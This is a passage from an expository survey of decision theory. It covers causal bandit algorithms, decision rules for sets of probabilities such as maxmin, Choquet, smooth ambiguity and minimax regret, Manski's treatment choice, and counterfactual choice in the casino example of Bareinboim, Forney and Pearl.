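A standard bandit algorithm can then choose among the remaining interventions. One of the algorithms they used has regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and a shorter list of interventions lowers the bound further. Regret here means the total reward lost by not choosing the best intervention every time. In their hardest test, there were five two-valued variables to act on. These are the results after 10,000 rounds, averaged over 300 runs:

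| Interventions considered | Number | Regret | Chance of choosing the best one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possibly optimal sets | 16 | 91.4 | 99% |
| All minimal sets | 75 | 472.4 | 97% |
| All combinations | 243 | 1,469.0 | 85% |
| Every variable at once | 32 | 2,784.8 | 0% |

The agent that set every variable at once could not find the best intervention, however many rounds it played, because that intervention was not among its options.

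The list changes if the agent cares about several outcomes. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2026) gives an example with two rewards. Setting a variable to 0 yields average rewards of 0 and 1, setting it to 1 yields 0.5 and 0, and leaving it alone yields 0.25 for both. Compared with leaving the variable alone, each intervention is better on one reward and worse on the other. But an agent who tosses a coin to choose between the interventions averages 0.25 and 0.5, so she never needs to leave the variable alone.

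Elahi and colleagues found that an earlier attempt to extend Lee and Bareinboim's method to several rewards included sets that can never be best. Their corrected criterion identifies exactly the sets that could be worth using in some model with the given graph. Their learning algorithm also discards interventions that a random mixture of others would beat, and its regret grows logarithmically.

### When the graph is unknown

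These methods assume that the agent knows the causal graph, but the doctor does not know it. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) consider an agent whose observations have narrowed the possible graphs to a class. Their algorithm looks for sets of variables that are possibly optimal in at least one graph in that class.

When the drug and the infection are related only through appetite, as in the earlier records, and there are no hidden common causes, the records fit the two chains and a third graph in which appetite affects both the drug and the infection. If the doctor could restore appetite directly, this would be at least as effective as the drug under all three graphs, so she would not need to test the drug.

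Park and Lee also use experiments from other populations to set bounds on what an intervention could achieve in the agent's own population. If the bounds show that one treatment would cure at most 40% of a doctor's patients and another at least 50%, she can rule out the first without trying it.

Assumptions about the form of the causal relationships can help too. *Causal Bandit Over Unknown Graphs* (2025) assumes that they are all linear. In its model, setting a variable to −1 changes the average reward by the same amount as setting it to 1, but in the opposite direction, so the agent needs to test only one of the two. The agent combines its test results with observational data through back-door adjustment.

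For an agent without a graph, it can be a mistake to find the direct causes of the reward first and then experiment only on those. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2025) proves this even when there are no hidden variables. It describes a system in which every variable stays at 0 unless someone intervenes. A few of the variables control all the others, and the reward comes only when those few are all set to 1. But setting them to 1 also switches on everything else, so the agent can't tell which variables produced the reward. To find out, she would have to try interventions that earn nothing. In such systems, any method that identifies the causes as reliably as a thorough search has regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

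Their alternative is to pick a random sample of interventions and run a standard bandit algorithm on it. This works because many interventions are equally good. Suppose there are eight variables with three values each, the agent can set all of them, and only one affects the reward. A third of the 3⁸ = 6,561 possible settings give that variable its best value. For 10,000 rounds, the method would sample about 14 settings, and the chance that none is among the best is about 0.3%. When the agent can set every variable, the worst-case regret is the same, up to logarithmic factors, as if she had known the direct causes from the start.

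In tests with one direct cause, versions of this approach that reused data had less than a twentieth of the regret of the existing methods. Shahverdikondori and colleagues expect learning causes and earning rewards to conflict less if the variables also vary by themselves, since the agent then learns about the causes even while choosing the best intervention. Their results also depend on there being no hidden variables. In Lee and Bareinboim's hardest test, which included hidden common causes, the best intervention was not among the 32 ways to set every variable.

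## Choosing with a range of probabilities

To average over causal models, the doctor needs a number for how strongly she believes in each one. The average does not depend on how much evidence supports that number, just as Savage's formula does not distinguish between the two climbers who both put the chance of a storm at 30%. Many economists and philosophers think the amount of evidence should sometimes matter, and they represent a lack of it by letting the agent hold a set of probabilities instead of one.

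### Risk, uncertainty and weight

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved the word "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that nobody can group them with similar cases and work out how often each outcome occurs. He thought this was typical of business decisions. In the same year, John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the *weight* of the argument for it. Probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, and weight on the total amount of relevant evidence. If one urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls and another holds them in unknown proportions, the probability of drawing white may be one half for both, but the argument for that figure has more weight for the first urn.

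Knight thought the distinction between risk and uncertainty made no difference to conduct when a person faces a single case, and Keynes doubted that the weight of evidence behind a probability had much practical significance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives an example of someone who may bet on three tennis matches. She knows that the players in the first match are evenly matched. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that one player is much better but not which one. By symmetry she should give each player a 50% chance in all three matches, yet it seems reasonable to bet only on the first.

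### An urn with 90 balls

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, used this intuition to challenge Savage directly. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and the agent chooses between bets 1 and 2, then between bets 3 and 4.

| | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
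| Bet 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3. In each pair, they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know. But no single probability distribution fits both choices. If the agent maximises expected utility and prefers bet 1 to bet 2, she thinks red is more likely than black. If she prefers bet 4 to bet 3, then

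P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

so she thinks black is more likely than red. Her utility for money makes no difference, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. Bets 1 and 2 both pay nothing on yellow, and bets 3 and 4 both pay $100 on yellow. The two pairs differ only in this payoff, so by the principle it should not affect whether she would rather win on red or on black.

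Some theorists called these choices a mistake. Howard Raiffa argued that someone who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3 should also prefer tossing a coin between bets 1 and 4 to tossing a coin between bets 2 and 3. But each coin toss gives her exactly a 50% chance of $100 whatever colour comes up, so she has no reason to prefer one to the other. Ellsberg replied that many reasonable people do not want to conform to Savage's axioms in such cases, and that their choices are deliberate and follow a simple rule.

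### Rules for a set of probabilities

Let C be the set of probability distributions that the agent takes seriously, and let EUₚ(f) be the expected utility of act f under distribution p. For the urn, C might contain every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3 and black anything from 0 to 2/3. We assign $100 a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) proposed *maxmin expected utility*, which values each act at its lowest expected utility:

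V(f) = the minimum of EUₚ(f) over all p in C

Bet 1 is worth 1/3 and bet 4 is worth 2/3 under every distribution in the set. Bet 2 could be worth as little as 0, if there are no black balls, and bet 3 as little as 1/3, if there are 60. The agent therefore prefers bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3, as most people do. She would have the same preferences without these extreme mixtures in the set, as long as black could be either less or more likely than red.

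Gilboa and Schmeidler, like Savage, derived their rule from axioms. They weakened the independence condition, so that mixing two acts with a third must preserve the agent's preference between them only if the third has the same value in every state. They also required that when she is indifferent between two acts, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. She prefers a coin toss between bets 2 and 3 to either bet, because a larger number of black balls raises the chance of winning one bet exactly as much as it lowers the chance of winning the other. She can therefore agree with Raiffa that the two coin tosses are equally good and still prefer bet 1 to bet 2.

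Maxmin can look too pessimistic. Leonid Hurwicz suggested valuing an act at a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utilities. With a weight of α on the highest, bet 2 is worth 2α/3, so the agent still prefers bet 1 if α is below one half but prefers bet 2 if α is above it.

Schmeidler (1989) also developed a rule that uses one weight for each event but does not require the weights to add up. Write v(E) for the weight of event E. An impossible event has a weight of 0, a certain one has a weight of 1, and making an event broader never reduces its weight. If the outcomes of an act, from worst to best, are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, its value is

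V(f) = u(x₁) + v(x₂ or better)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + v(xₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

To calculate Choquet expected utility, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the weight of doing at least that well. If the weights are ordinary probabilities, the result is ordinary expected utility. For the urn, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives black a weight of 1/9 and "red or yellow" a weight of 4/9. Exactly one of these two events must happen, but their weights add up to only 5/9. The shortfall reflects how little the agent knows about the number of black balls. These weights lead to the same choices as maxmin if she thinks the urn holds between 10 and 50 black balls.

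Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji (2005) separated what the agent believes from how much she dislikes ambiguity. In their *smooth model*, she has a probability μ for each distribution in the set, like the doctor who has a probability for each causal model. But before averaging, she applies a function φ to the expected utilities:

V(f) = μ(p₁)φ(EU₁(f)) + μ(p₂)φ(EU₂(f)) + …

where EU₁(f) is the expected utility of f under p₁, and so on. If φ is a straight line, this ranks acts as the plain average does. If φ curves downwards, low expected utilities hurt more than equally high ones help, so the agent prefers acts whose expected utility varies less across the distributions. As the curvature grows without limit, the ranking approaches that of maxmin. Suppose the agent thinks the urn is equally likely to contain no black balls or 60, and let φ be the square root. The table compares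 her values for the bets with those from the two previous rules.

| | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maxmin | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Choquet | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Smooth | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

In work from the 1980s, Truman Bewley dropped the assumption that the agent can compare all acts. She prefers f to g only if EUₚ(f) is higher than EUₚ(g) for *every* p in C. If neither act is better for every p, she has no preference between them, and Bewley added that she then keeps whatever she already has. For example, she won't swap a ticket for bet 2 for a ticket for bet 1, or the reverse. Bewley's theory therefore allows the usual choices from the urn but doesn't explain them.

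Philosophers have proposed similar rules that only determine which acts are permissible. Maximality permits an act unless some single alternative is better under every distribution in the set. E-admissibility is stricter and permits an act only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. Suppose the agent can bet $100 on black, bet $100 on yellow or take $30 for certain, and utility is proportional to money. One of the two colours always has a probability of at least 1/3, so the $30 is never best and is not E-admissible. But it is maximal, because neither bet beats it under every distribution. A maxmin agent would take the $30.

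*Minimax regret*, which Savage described in 1951, compares each act with the best one available. The regret of an act under p is

R(f, p) = the highest EUₚ of any available act − EUₚ(f)

and the agent chooses the act whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the urn with 0 to 60 black balls, the largest regret is 1/3 for all four bets within their pairs. An agent who follows this rule is indifferent in both choices, so it does not explain what people do. It has had more influence in the study of medical and public policy.

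### When complete records leave a range

An agent can learn about the urn by drawing more balls, putting each one back. Manski (1999), in *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems*, studied a range that more data of the same kind would not narrow. A planner has complete records of which treatments people received and how they fared, but nobody has observed how the treated people would have done without treatment, or the untreated people with it.

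Suppose that 80% of patients took a treatment and half of them recovered, while 75% of the untreated recovered. If everyone had taken the treatment, the recovery rate would have been

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (the unknown rate at which the untreated would have recovered with it)

The unknown rate lies between 0 and 1, so the total lies between 0.40 and 0.60. If nobody had taken the treatment, the recovery rate would have been 0.2 × 0.75 plus 0.8 times another unknown rate, which puts it between 0.15 and 0.95. Compared with treating no one, treating everyone could therefore raise the recovery rate by as much as 0.45 or lower it by as much as 0.55.

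The doctor's case raises both the complaint about causes and the complaint about evidence. She knows the exact observational probability of every recorded event. She is uncertain only about the interventional probabilities, and nothing in her records favours one part of the range over another.

Manski proved that when the planner makes no further assumptions, the range for the difference between two treatments always includes zero. With a yes-or-no outcome such as recovery, treating everyone would be certain to do better than treating no one only if the patients known to have recovered with the treatment and those known not to have recovered without it together made up more than 100% of all patients, which is impossible. By the same argument, the planner can't be certain that treating no one would do better.

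The decision rules give different answers in this example. To apply the smooth model, suppose each unknown rate is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and φ is again the square root.

| Rule | Value compared | Treat everyone | Treat no one | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maxmin | lowest recovery rate | 0.40 | 0.15 | treat |
| Minimax regret | largest regret | 0.55 | 0.45 | do not treat |
| Smooth model | average of φ | 0.70 | 0.68 | treat |
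| Single average | average recovery rate | 0.50 | 0.55 | do not treat |
| Bewley | all recovery rates | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.15 to 0.95 | no preference |

A maxmin doctor treats everyone because at least 40% will then recover. She gives up a possible 95% recovery rate to avoid a possible 15% one. A doctor who minimises regret looks at how far she might fall short of the best choice, and treating everyone could leave her further short. With only these two options, minimax regret amounts to comparing the midpoints of the ranges, so it leads to the same choice as the plain average, even though the doctor never assigns probabilities to the unknown rates.

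If the doctor can divide her patients into groups, minimax regret leads to a different policy. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, gives the share of people who should receive a treatment as

(largest possible gain from treating) / (largest possible gain + largest possible loss)

This is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.55), so she should treat 45% of patients, chosen at random. If treatment is worse by 0.55, her regret is 0.45 × 0.55. If it is better by 0.45, her regret is 0.55 × 0.45. Both are about 0.25, roughly half of her largest regret if she treated no one. A maxmin doctor would still treat everyone.

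Manski recommends minimax regret because a policy with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever the truth is. He compares dividing patients between treatments to diversifying investments. Critics object that dividing patients treats similar people differently. Manski replies that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, though he accepts that they end up with different ones. Dividing patients at random also creates an experiment, so the doctor can narrow the range of probabilities before she treats the next group.

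But minimax regret can make a choice depend on an option that the agent rejects. Suppose a second drug becomes available, and the doctor knows that its recovery rate would be 1.05 minus the rate without any treatment. With the new drug, 90% of patients would recover if the untreated rate were 15%, but only 10% would recover if the untreated rate were 95%. If she has to choose the same option for all her patients, the largest regret is now 0.75 for no treatment, 0.55 for the original treatment and 0.85 for the new drug. She switches from no treatment to the original treatment, although she has learned nothing new about either and rejects the new drug. A maxmin doctor's ranking of the original options would not change.

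Further assumptions can narrow the range, but different assumptions may lead to opposite decisions. If treated and untreated patients were otherwise alike, the recovery rates are 0.50 with treatment and 0.75 without it, so the doctor should not treat. If instead the treatment never prevents recovery, treating everyone would lead to a recovery rate between 0.55 and 0.60, and treating no one to a rate between 0.15 and 0.55, so she should treat. Both assumptions fit the records. Stronger assumptions also make conclusions less believable, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

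The doctor in this example has unlimited records. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) also studies the maximum regret of treatment rules when the planner has only a sample. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, show that the usual criteria then do little to settle which treatment rule to choose. In their main example, a government considering a policy has noisy estimates of its effect in other countries. The government assumes that the policy has similar effects in similar countries, but this does not always determine whether the policy would help at home.

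Statisticians usually begin by discarding inadmissible rules. A rule is inadmissible if another does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that in a broad class of such problems, no rules are inadmissible. Even adopting the policy only when the foreign estimates are bad is admissible. For some true effects abroad, the policy could be either good or bad at home, so any change that makes adoption more likely does harm if the policy is bad at home.

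A government using maxmin would keep the status quo whatever the estimates were. It chooses its rule before seeing any data, and under any rule that sometimes adopts the policy, the worst case is that the policy does harm. The doctor with complete records avoids this result because she takes the worst case only over the possibilities the records don't rule out. Minimax regret uses the estimates, but if they leave enough uncertainty, infinitely many rules minimise maximum regret, and these can lead to quite different policies for the same data. All of these rules sometimes randomise, and Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest the one that randomises least often.

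### Changing plans and refusing information

Agents with sets of probabilities can have problems when they learn something before they act. Suppose someone draws a ball from the urn and will tell the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, she gets $100. If not, she can bet $100 on red or on black.

Planning to bet on black is equivalent to choosing bet 4, and planning to bet on red to choosing bet 3. A maxmin agent therefore plans to bet on black. Then she learns that the ball is not yellow. If she updates every distribution in her set by conditional probability, the probability of red now ranges from 1/3 (if there are 60 black balls) to 1 (if there are none), and the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. Red has the higher minimum, so she abandons her plan and bets on red. This reversal is called dynamic inconsistency. An agent who updates a single distribution in the same way would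 have no reason to change her mind.

New information can also make a set wider. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from a second urn, whose balls are black and yellow in unknown proportion. The agent's probability for heads is exactly 1/2. She then learns that the results "match", meaning either heads and black or tails and yellow. If b is the proportion of black balls, the probability of heads is now

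(½ × b) / (½ × b + ½ × (1 − b)) = b

which could be anything from 0 to 1. If she had learned that the results did not match, it would have been 1 − b, which could also be anything from 0 to 1. Her precise probability becomes completely vague whichever she learns. Statisticians call this dilation.

A maxmin agent might pay to avoid learning whether the results match. Suppose she can buy a $40 ticket that pays $100 on heads, and her utility is proportional to money. Before she learns whether they match, her expected profit from the ticket is $10, so she would buy it. Once she knows, her lowest expected profit is −$40, so she would refuse. She would therefore pay up to $10 not to be told, much as the evidential agent in Newcomb's problem would pay not to look inside the box.

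Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2009) concluded from problems like these that the usual choices from the urn are better explained as mistakes than as rational preferences. Others have tried to repair the theory, but each repair has a cost:

- The agent can stick to her original plan and bet on black. But when the time comes, she will be choosing a bet that she then considers worse.
- She can predict that she will change her mind and plan around it, an approach that Marciano Siniscalchi has defended. She is no longer surprised by her own choices, but she may still pay to avoid information.
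- She can update in a way that preserves her plan. Eran Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) showed how, for example by dropping the distributions in which black is less likely than red. But what she believes about the ball then depends on what she had planned to do.
- She can start with a larger set. Larry Epstein and Schneider (2003) proved that a maxmin agent never abandons her plan if her set includes every combination of her initial probabilities for what she might learn with her later probabilities given what she learns.

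In the example, Epstein and Schneider's condition requires her to combine a zero probability of yellow with probabilities of both 1/3 and 1 for red given "not yellow". She must also combine a 2/3 probability of yellow with a 1/3 probability of red given "not yellow", which makes the overall probability of red 1/9. She then plans to bet on red and does so. But her set no longer reflects the one thing she knew for certain, that a third of the balls are red. She also no longer prefers bet 4 to bet 3, so with this repair the theory no longer explains the choices it was meant to explain.

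Dilation is easier to defend as a matter of belief. Once the agent knows that the results match, she knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the ball is black. James Joyce and others argue that if she has no idea how likely black is, she should now have no idea how likely heads is. But their argument does not make it less strange to pay to avoid the information.

### Should probabilities be sharp?

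Adam Elga (2010) argued that no rule for choosing with a set of probabilities is satisfactory. In an example of his, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems absurd to name an exact probability that the next item will be toothpaste too. Suppose the agent's set runs from 10% to 90%. She is offered two bets, one straight after the other, and knows in advance that both are coming:

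| | Toothpaste | Something else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |

If she takes both, she gains $5 whatever happens, so refusing both would be foolish. An agent with a single probability p never refuses both if she values money linearly. Bet A has a positive expected value when p is below 60%, and bet B when p is above 40%, so at least one of them is always worth taking. But for the agent with a set of probabilities, each bet on its own has a lowest expected value of −$7.50, so she refuses both if she applies maxmin to each bet separately.

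A maxmin agent who looks ahead avoids this by taking both bets. If she takes bet A, she will want bet B too, because adding it turns a risky position into a certain $5. If she refuses bet A, she will also refuse bet B and get nothing.

Elga's argument is harder to answer for rules that only permit or forbid choices. Under E-admissibility, the agent may refuse bet A because she intends to take only bet B, which is the best plan if toothpaste is more than 60% likely. She may then refuse bet B too, since that is best if toothpaste is less than 40% likely. Each refusal is permissible, but by making both she gives up a sure $5. We could require her to take bet B because she refused bet A, but Elga objects that the refused bet no longer affects what she can win or lose, so it is unclear why it should matter. One reply is that we can also judge whole sequences of choices, and that this sequence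 is irrational even though neither step is. This reply accepts that an agent can choose rationally at every step and still end up with a plainly bad plan.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of whether sets of probabilities are reasonable as beliefs from whether they lead to good decisions. Elga's argument is about decisions, and it does not establish which exact probability the agent's evidence about the stranger's bag supports.

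### How common is ambiguity aversion?

Ellsberg presented his urns as thought experiments. Later researchers ran them and generally found that most people prefer known odds, whether they are students, business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries or executives. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson (1979) varied the proportion of red balls and found that people violated the sure-thing principle most often when about a third of the balls were red, as in the original urn.

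But the preference for clear bets over vague ones depends heavily on how the experimenter presents them. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky (1995) found that it shrank substantially when people priced each bet separately instead of comparing them. This is hard to reconcile with theories that treat ambiguity aversion as a stable attitude, since the urn is equally ambiguous in both cases.

Aversion to ambiguity also depends on the odds and on whether people stand to gain or lose. If an urn holds 100 balls in up to ten colours, in unknown proportions, many people would rather bet on one colour than accept a known 10% chance of winning, perhaps because they hope the true chance is higher. A maxmin agent whose set treats the colours alike would never prefer the bet, but Schmeidler's weights can allow it. Martin Kocher, Amrei Lahno and Stefan Trautmann (2018) tested more than 500 people and found the usual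 aversion for moderately likely gains. For losses and for unlikely gains, most people were neutral or preferred ambiguity. In a representative survey of Americans, Stephen Dimmock and colleagues (2016) classified 52% as averse to ambiguity, 10% as neutral and 38% as attracted to it.

Yoram Halevy (2007) compared ambiguous urns with two-stage lotteries, in which a first draw with known odds determines the contents of the urn for the second draw. People who correctly combined the two stages into one probability were typically neutral towards ambiguity. Some of what looks like caution about missing evidence may therefore be difficulty with compound probabilities. The smooth model can describe people who have this difficulty, because it does not combine the two stages into a single average, but describing their choices does not show that those choices are rational.

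### Games between players with sets of beliefs

In a Nash equilibrium, each player in effect has correct and precise beliefs about what the others will do. If players hold sets of beliefs instead, outcomes that occur in no Nash equilibrium can be stable.

The deterrence game is an example. An attack costs both sides 1,000 if the threat is real, and all the other payoffs are between −1 and 1. Suppose the deterrer thinks the probability of an attack is somewhere between 0 and 1%, and the adversary thinks the same about the probability that the threat is real. Both use maxmin. Their lowest expected utilities are:

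| Player | Riskier act | Safer act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterrer | real threat: −9.01 | bluff: −0.01 |
| Adversary | attack: −9.01 | hold back: −0.01 |

The deterrer bluffs and the adversary holds back. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because a deterrer certain that no attack would come would make the threat real, and an adversary certain of a bluff would attack. The players would act the same way if each had a single probability of 1%, but then their beliefs would be wrong, whereas here each player's set of probabilities includes what the other actually does.

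Whether this counts as an equilibrium depends on how closely the sets must fit the other player's behaviour. Klibanoff (1996) requires only that each set include the opponent's actual strategy, so bluffing and holding back form an equilibrium. Kin Chung Lo (1996) requires every strategy in the set to be a best reply for the opponent. Attacking is not a best reply for this adversary, so the deterrer would have to rule it out and would then make the threat real. Under both definitions, every Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is still an equilibrium, with each set containing a single belief. Klibanoff's definition can add many more equilibria, which makes it harder to predict what players will do.

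Sets of beliefs also change the role of randomising. Suppose a player hides in one of two rooms and thinks the probability that her opponent will search the left one is between 30% and 70%. Each room gives her at least a 30% chance of escape, but tossing a coin to choose between them gives her exactly 50%. She therefore strictly prefers the coin, whereas in a Nash equilibrium she would be indifferent between it and the rooms. But once the coin has landed, the room it picked guarantees her only a 30% chance, so she would rather toss it again.

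Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji (2020) study games with hidden types and several moves, where this kind of inconsistency could break an equilibrium. They require each player's strategy to remain optimal at every point where she might have to act, and show that a generalised form of Bayesian updating meets this requirement. Even then, ambiguity aversion allows equilibria that would be impossible without it for players who share the same beliefs. In some of them, a player gains by deliberately keeping the others unsure of the odds.

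## Counterfactual information in a single agent's choice

*Causation and Decision Theory* (Pearl, 2021) restates a rule for ranking acts that requires only interventional probabilities. An agent might also need counterfactual probabilities, because what she was about to do may be evidence about her situation, and because she may care about what would have happened if she had acted differently.

### The casino

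In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) imagine a casino with two slot machines. Half the gamblers are drunk, and the machines' lights blink half the time, independently of who is playing. Without realising it, sober gamblers go to machine 1 when the lights are steady and machine 2 when they blink. Drunk gamblers do the opposite. The casino knows this, and its machines can detect who is drunk, so it sets the chances of winning as follows. Bold type marks the machine that attracts the gambler.

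| | Sober, steady | Sober, blinking | Drunk, steady | Drunk, blinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine 1 | **10%** | 50% | 40% | **20%** |
| Machine 2 | 50% | **10%** | **20%** | 40% |

Gamblers who play as they please win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a win rate of at least 30%, so inspectors test the machines by recruiting gamblers and assigning them to machines at random. These gamblers win 30% of the time on either machine, and the casino passes. An agent who knew only these results would be indifferent between the machines.

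But suppose she notices that she is about to play machine 1. Then she is either sober with steady lights or drunk with blinking ones, and the two are equally likely. Her chance of winning is 15% on machine 1 (the average of 10% and 20%) and 45% on machine 2 (the average of 50% and 40%). If she is about to play machine 2, these figures are reversed. She should therefore always switch.

| How the gambler chooses | Chance of winning |
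| --- | --- |
| Follows her inclination | 15% |
| Lets a coin decide | 30% |
| Goes against her inclination | 45% |

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl's general rule is to choose the act a that maximises

E[Y_a | inclination x′]

where x′ is what the agent was about to do and Y_a is the reward she would get from a. Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Rationality*, extend the idea to games.

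Even when average effects favour one act, always choosing that act may not be the best policy. In a second version of the casino, gamblers left to themselves win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2. Under random assignment, machine 2 is slightly better, with a win rate of 37.5% compared with 35% on machine 1. But an agent who always goes against her inclination wins 45% of the time, more than she would by always playing either machine.

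### How to learn the rates

With two acts, the agent can work out the missing rates from observational and experimental data. Half of the gamblers whom the inspectors send to machine 2 would have played it anyway, and they win 15% of the time. The whole group wins 30% of the time, so

0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × (the rate for those inclined to machine 1) = 0.30

and the unknown rate is 45%. This assumes that a gambler who would have chosen machine 2 has the same chance of winning when an inspector sends her there, an assumption known as consistency. With three machines, the same equation would contain two unknown rates, so these data would not be enough.

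The agent can instead run an experiment that keeps track of inclinations:

1. She gets to the point of acting, stops, and records what she was about to do.
2. She picks her actual act at random.
3. She records the reward for that combination of inclination and act.
4. After enough rounds, she chooses whichever act has earned the most on average given her current inclination.

The inspectors randomised too, but they didn't ask the gamblers which machine they wanted to play, so their results mix the two groups.

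The procedure works only if the agent can detect her inclination, can stop to record it without changing it, and is free to override it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maintains that the casino example is far from contrived, but *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) points out that in medicine, overruling a patient's or doctor's choice is often impossible or unethical.

### Is the inclination just another observed variable?

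One reviewer of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, in comments published by the machine learning conference NIPS, objected that the casino is "just" a contextual bandit, meaning a bandit problem in which the agent observes some feature of her situation before each choice. If her inclination is such a feature, she can use an ordinary rule and pick the machine with the best results among people who share that inclination. Another reviewer suggested renaming the options "follow the inclination" and "go against it". A standard algorithm would then soon learn to prefer the second.

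Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl agreed that an algorithm could succeed by treating the inclination as context. Whether their rule is counterfactual depends on how we draw the causal model. If a single variable represents both the inclination and the act, then asking how someone inclined to machine 1 would do on machine 2 means changing a value that the variable already has. If the inclination is a separate variable that comes before the act, the same question is about the effect of an intervention within a subgroup:

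E[Y | do(a), inclination = x′]

Dawid and Senn take the second approach in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023). They think counterfactuals should play no part in such decisions, yet they derive the same rates by treating a patient's intention to take a drug like any other recorded feature. Similarly, in the tickle defence in Newcomb's problem, the agent takes account of her own motives before she compares her acts.

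The causal analysis does help the agent learn faster. By consistency, the records of ordinary gamblers already show what happens to people who follow their inclination, so she only has to learn what happens to those who go against it. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tested this with Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm that chooses each act with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. These are the average regrets after 1,000 rounds, compared with a player who knows who is drunk and whether the lights are blinking:

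| Algorithm | Casino | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the inclination | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Treats it as context | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Also uses the gamblers' records | 0.9 | 4.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from recording the inclination. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an algorithm that ignores the inclination has regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while one that treats it as context eventually learns the right policy. The advantage of using the gamblers' records is therefore temporary. The first reviewer complained that the last comparison was unfair, since only the causal algorithm used those records. The causal algorithm also gave extra weight to whichever machine looked better.

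Raghavan and Bareinboim note in *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making* (2024) that using the records without a causal justification can slow learning, because the records may favour the wrong act. An algorithm that starts from them then has to unlearn this. They describe a court that sends drug offenders to counselling or peer support. A fifth of the defendants are high-risk. When the judge decides, 75% of high-risk defendants but only 25% of low-risk ones stay out of trouble for three months. In a trial, the better treatment succeeds 60% of the time in both groups. An agent could let the judge decide for high-risk defendants and give everyone else the better treatment, which would succeed 63% of the time overall. Following the judge for high-risk defendants and doing the opposite of what the judge would do for low-risk ones raises the success rate to 75%. In simulations, an algorithm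 that used the judge's decision only as context took about 200 more rounds to settle on this policy than one that also used past records.

### Which counterfactuals can an agent sample?

The casino procedure samples from a counterfactual distribution, since it records what someone was about to do together with the result of a different act. Researchers had generally assumed that no experiment could do this. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) works out which distributions are *realizable*, meaning that an agent can draw samples from them by some sequence of physical actions.

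The actions include choosing a case at random, measuring a variable and randomising an act. In some settings, the agent can also change the value that one of a variable's effects responds to, without changing the variable itself. Suppose software issues speeding tickets from traffic videos, and auditors want to know whether a car's colour influences the software's decisions. If they recolour a car in the video, the software responds to the new colour, while everyone on the road has already responded to the old one. The auditors can then separate the direct effect of colour on the ticket from any effect it has through the car's speed.

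The main constraint is that a case can go through each causal process only once. Even if an antidote reversed a drug's effects, the patient's body might have changed, so a second test would in effect be on a different patient. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that, for an agent who can carry out every such experiment, a distribution is realizable if and only if it never requires the same variable under two different conditions. This condition applies to the variables the agent wants to measure and to all the variables that influence them in the causal graph.

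| What the agent wants to sample | Realizable? |
| --- | --- |
| What someone was about to do, with the result of another act | Yes |
| How two departments respond to one applicant, when each sees a different name | Yes |
| How a patient fared, with how she would have fared under another act | No |
| How a patient would fare with a drug, with how she would fare without it | No |

In their work on causal decisions, Park and Lee use this criterion to check which counterfactuals an agent can measure. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) studies what else the agent can infer from such samples.

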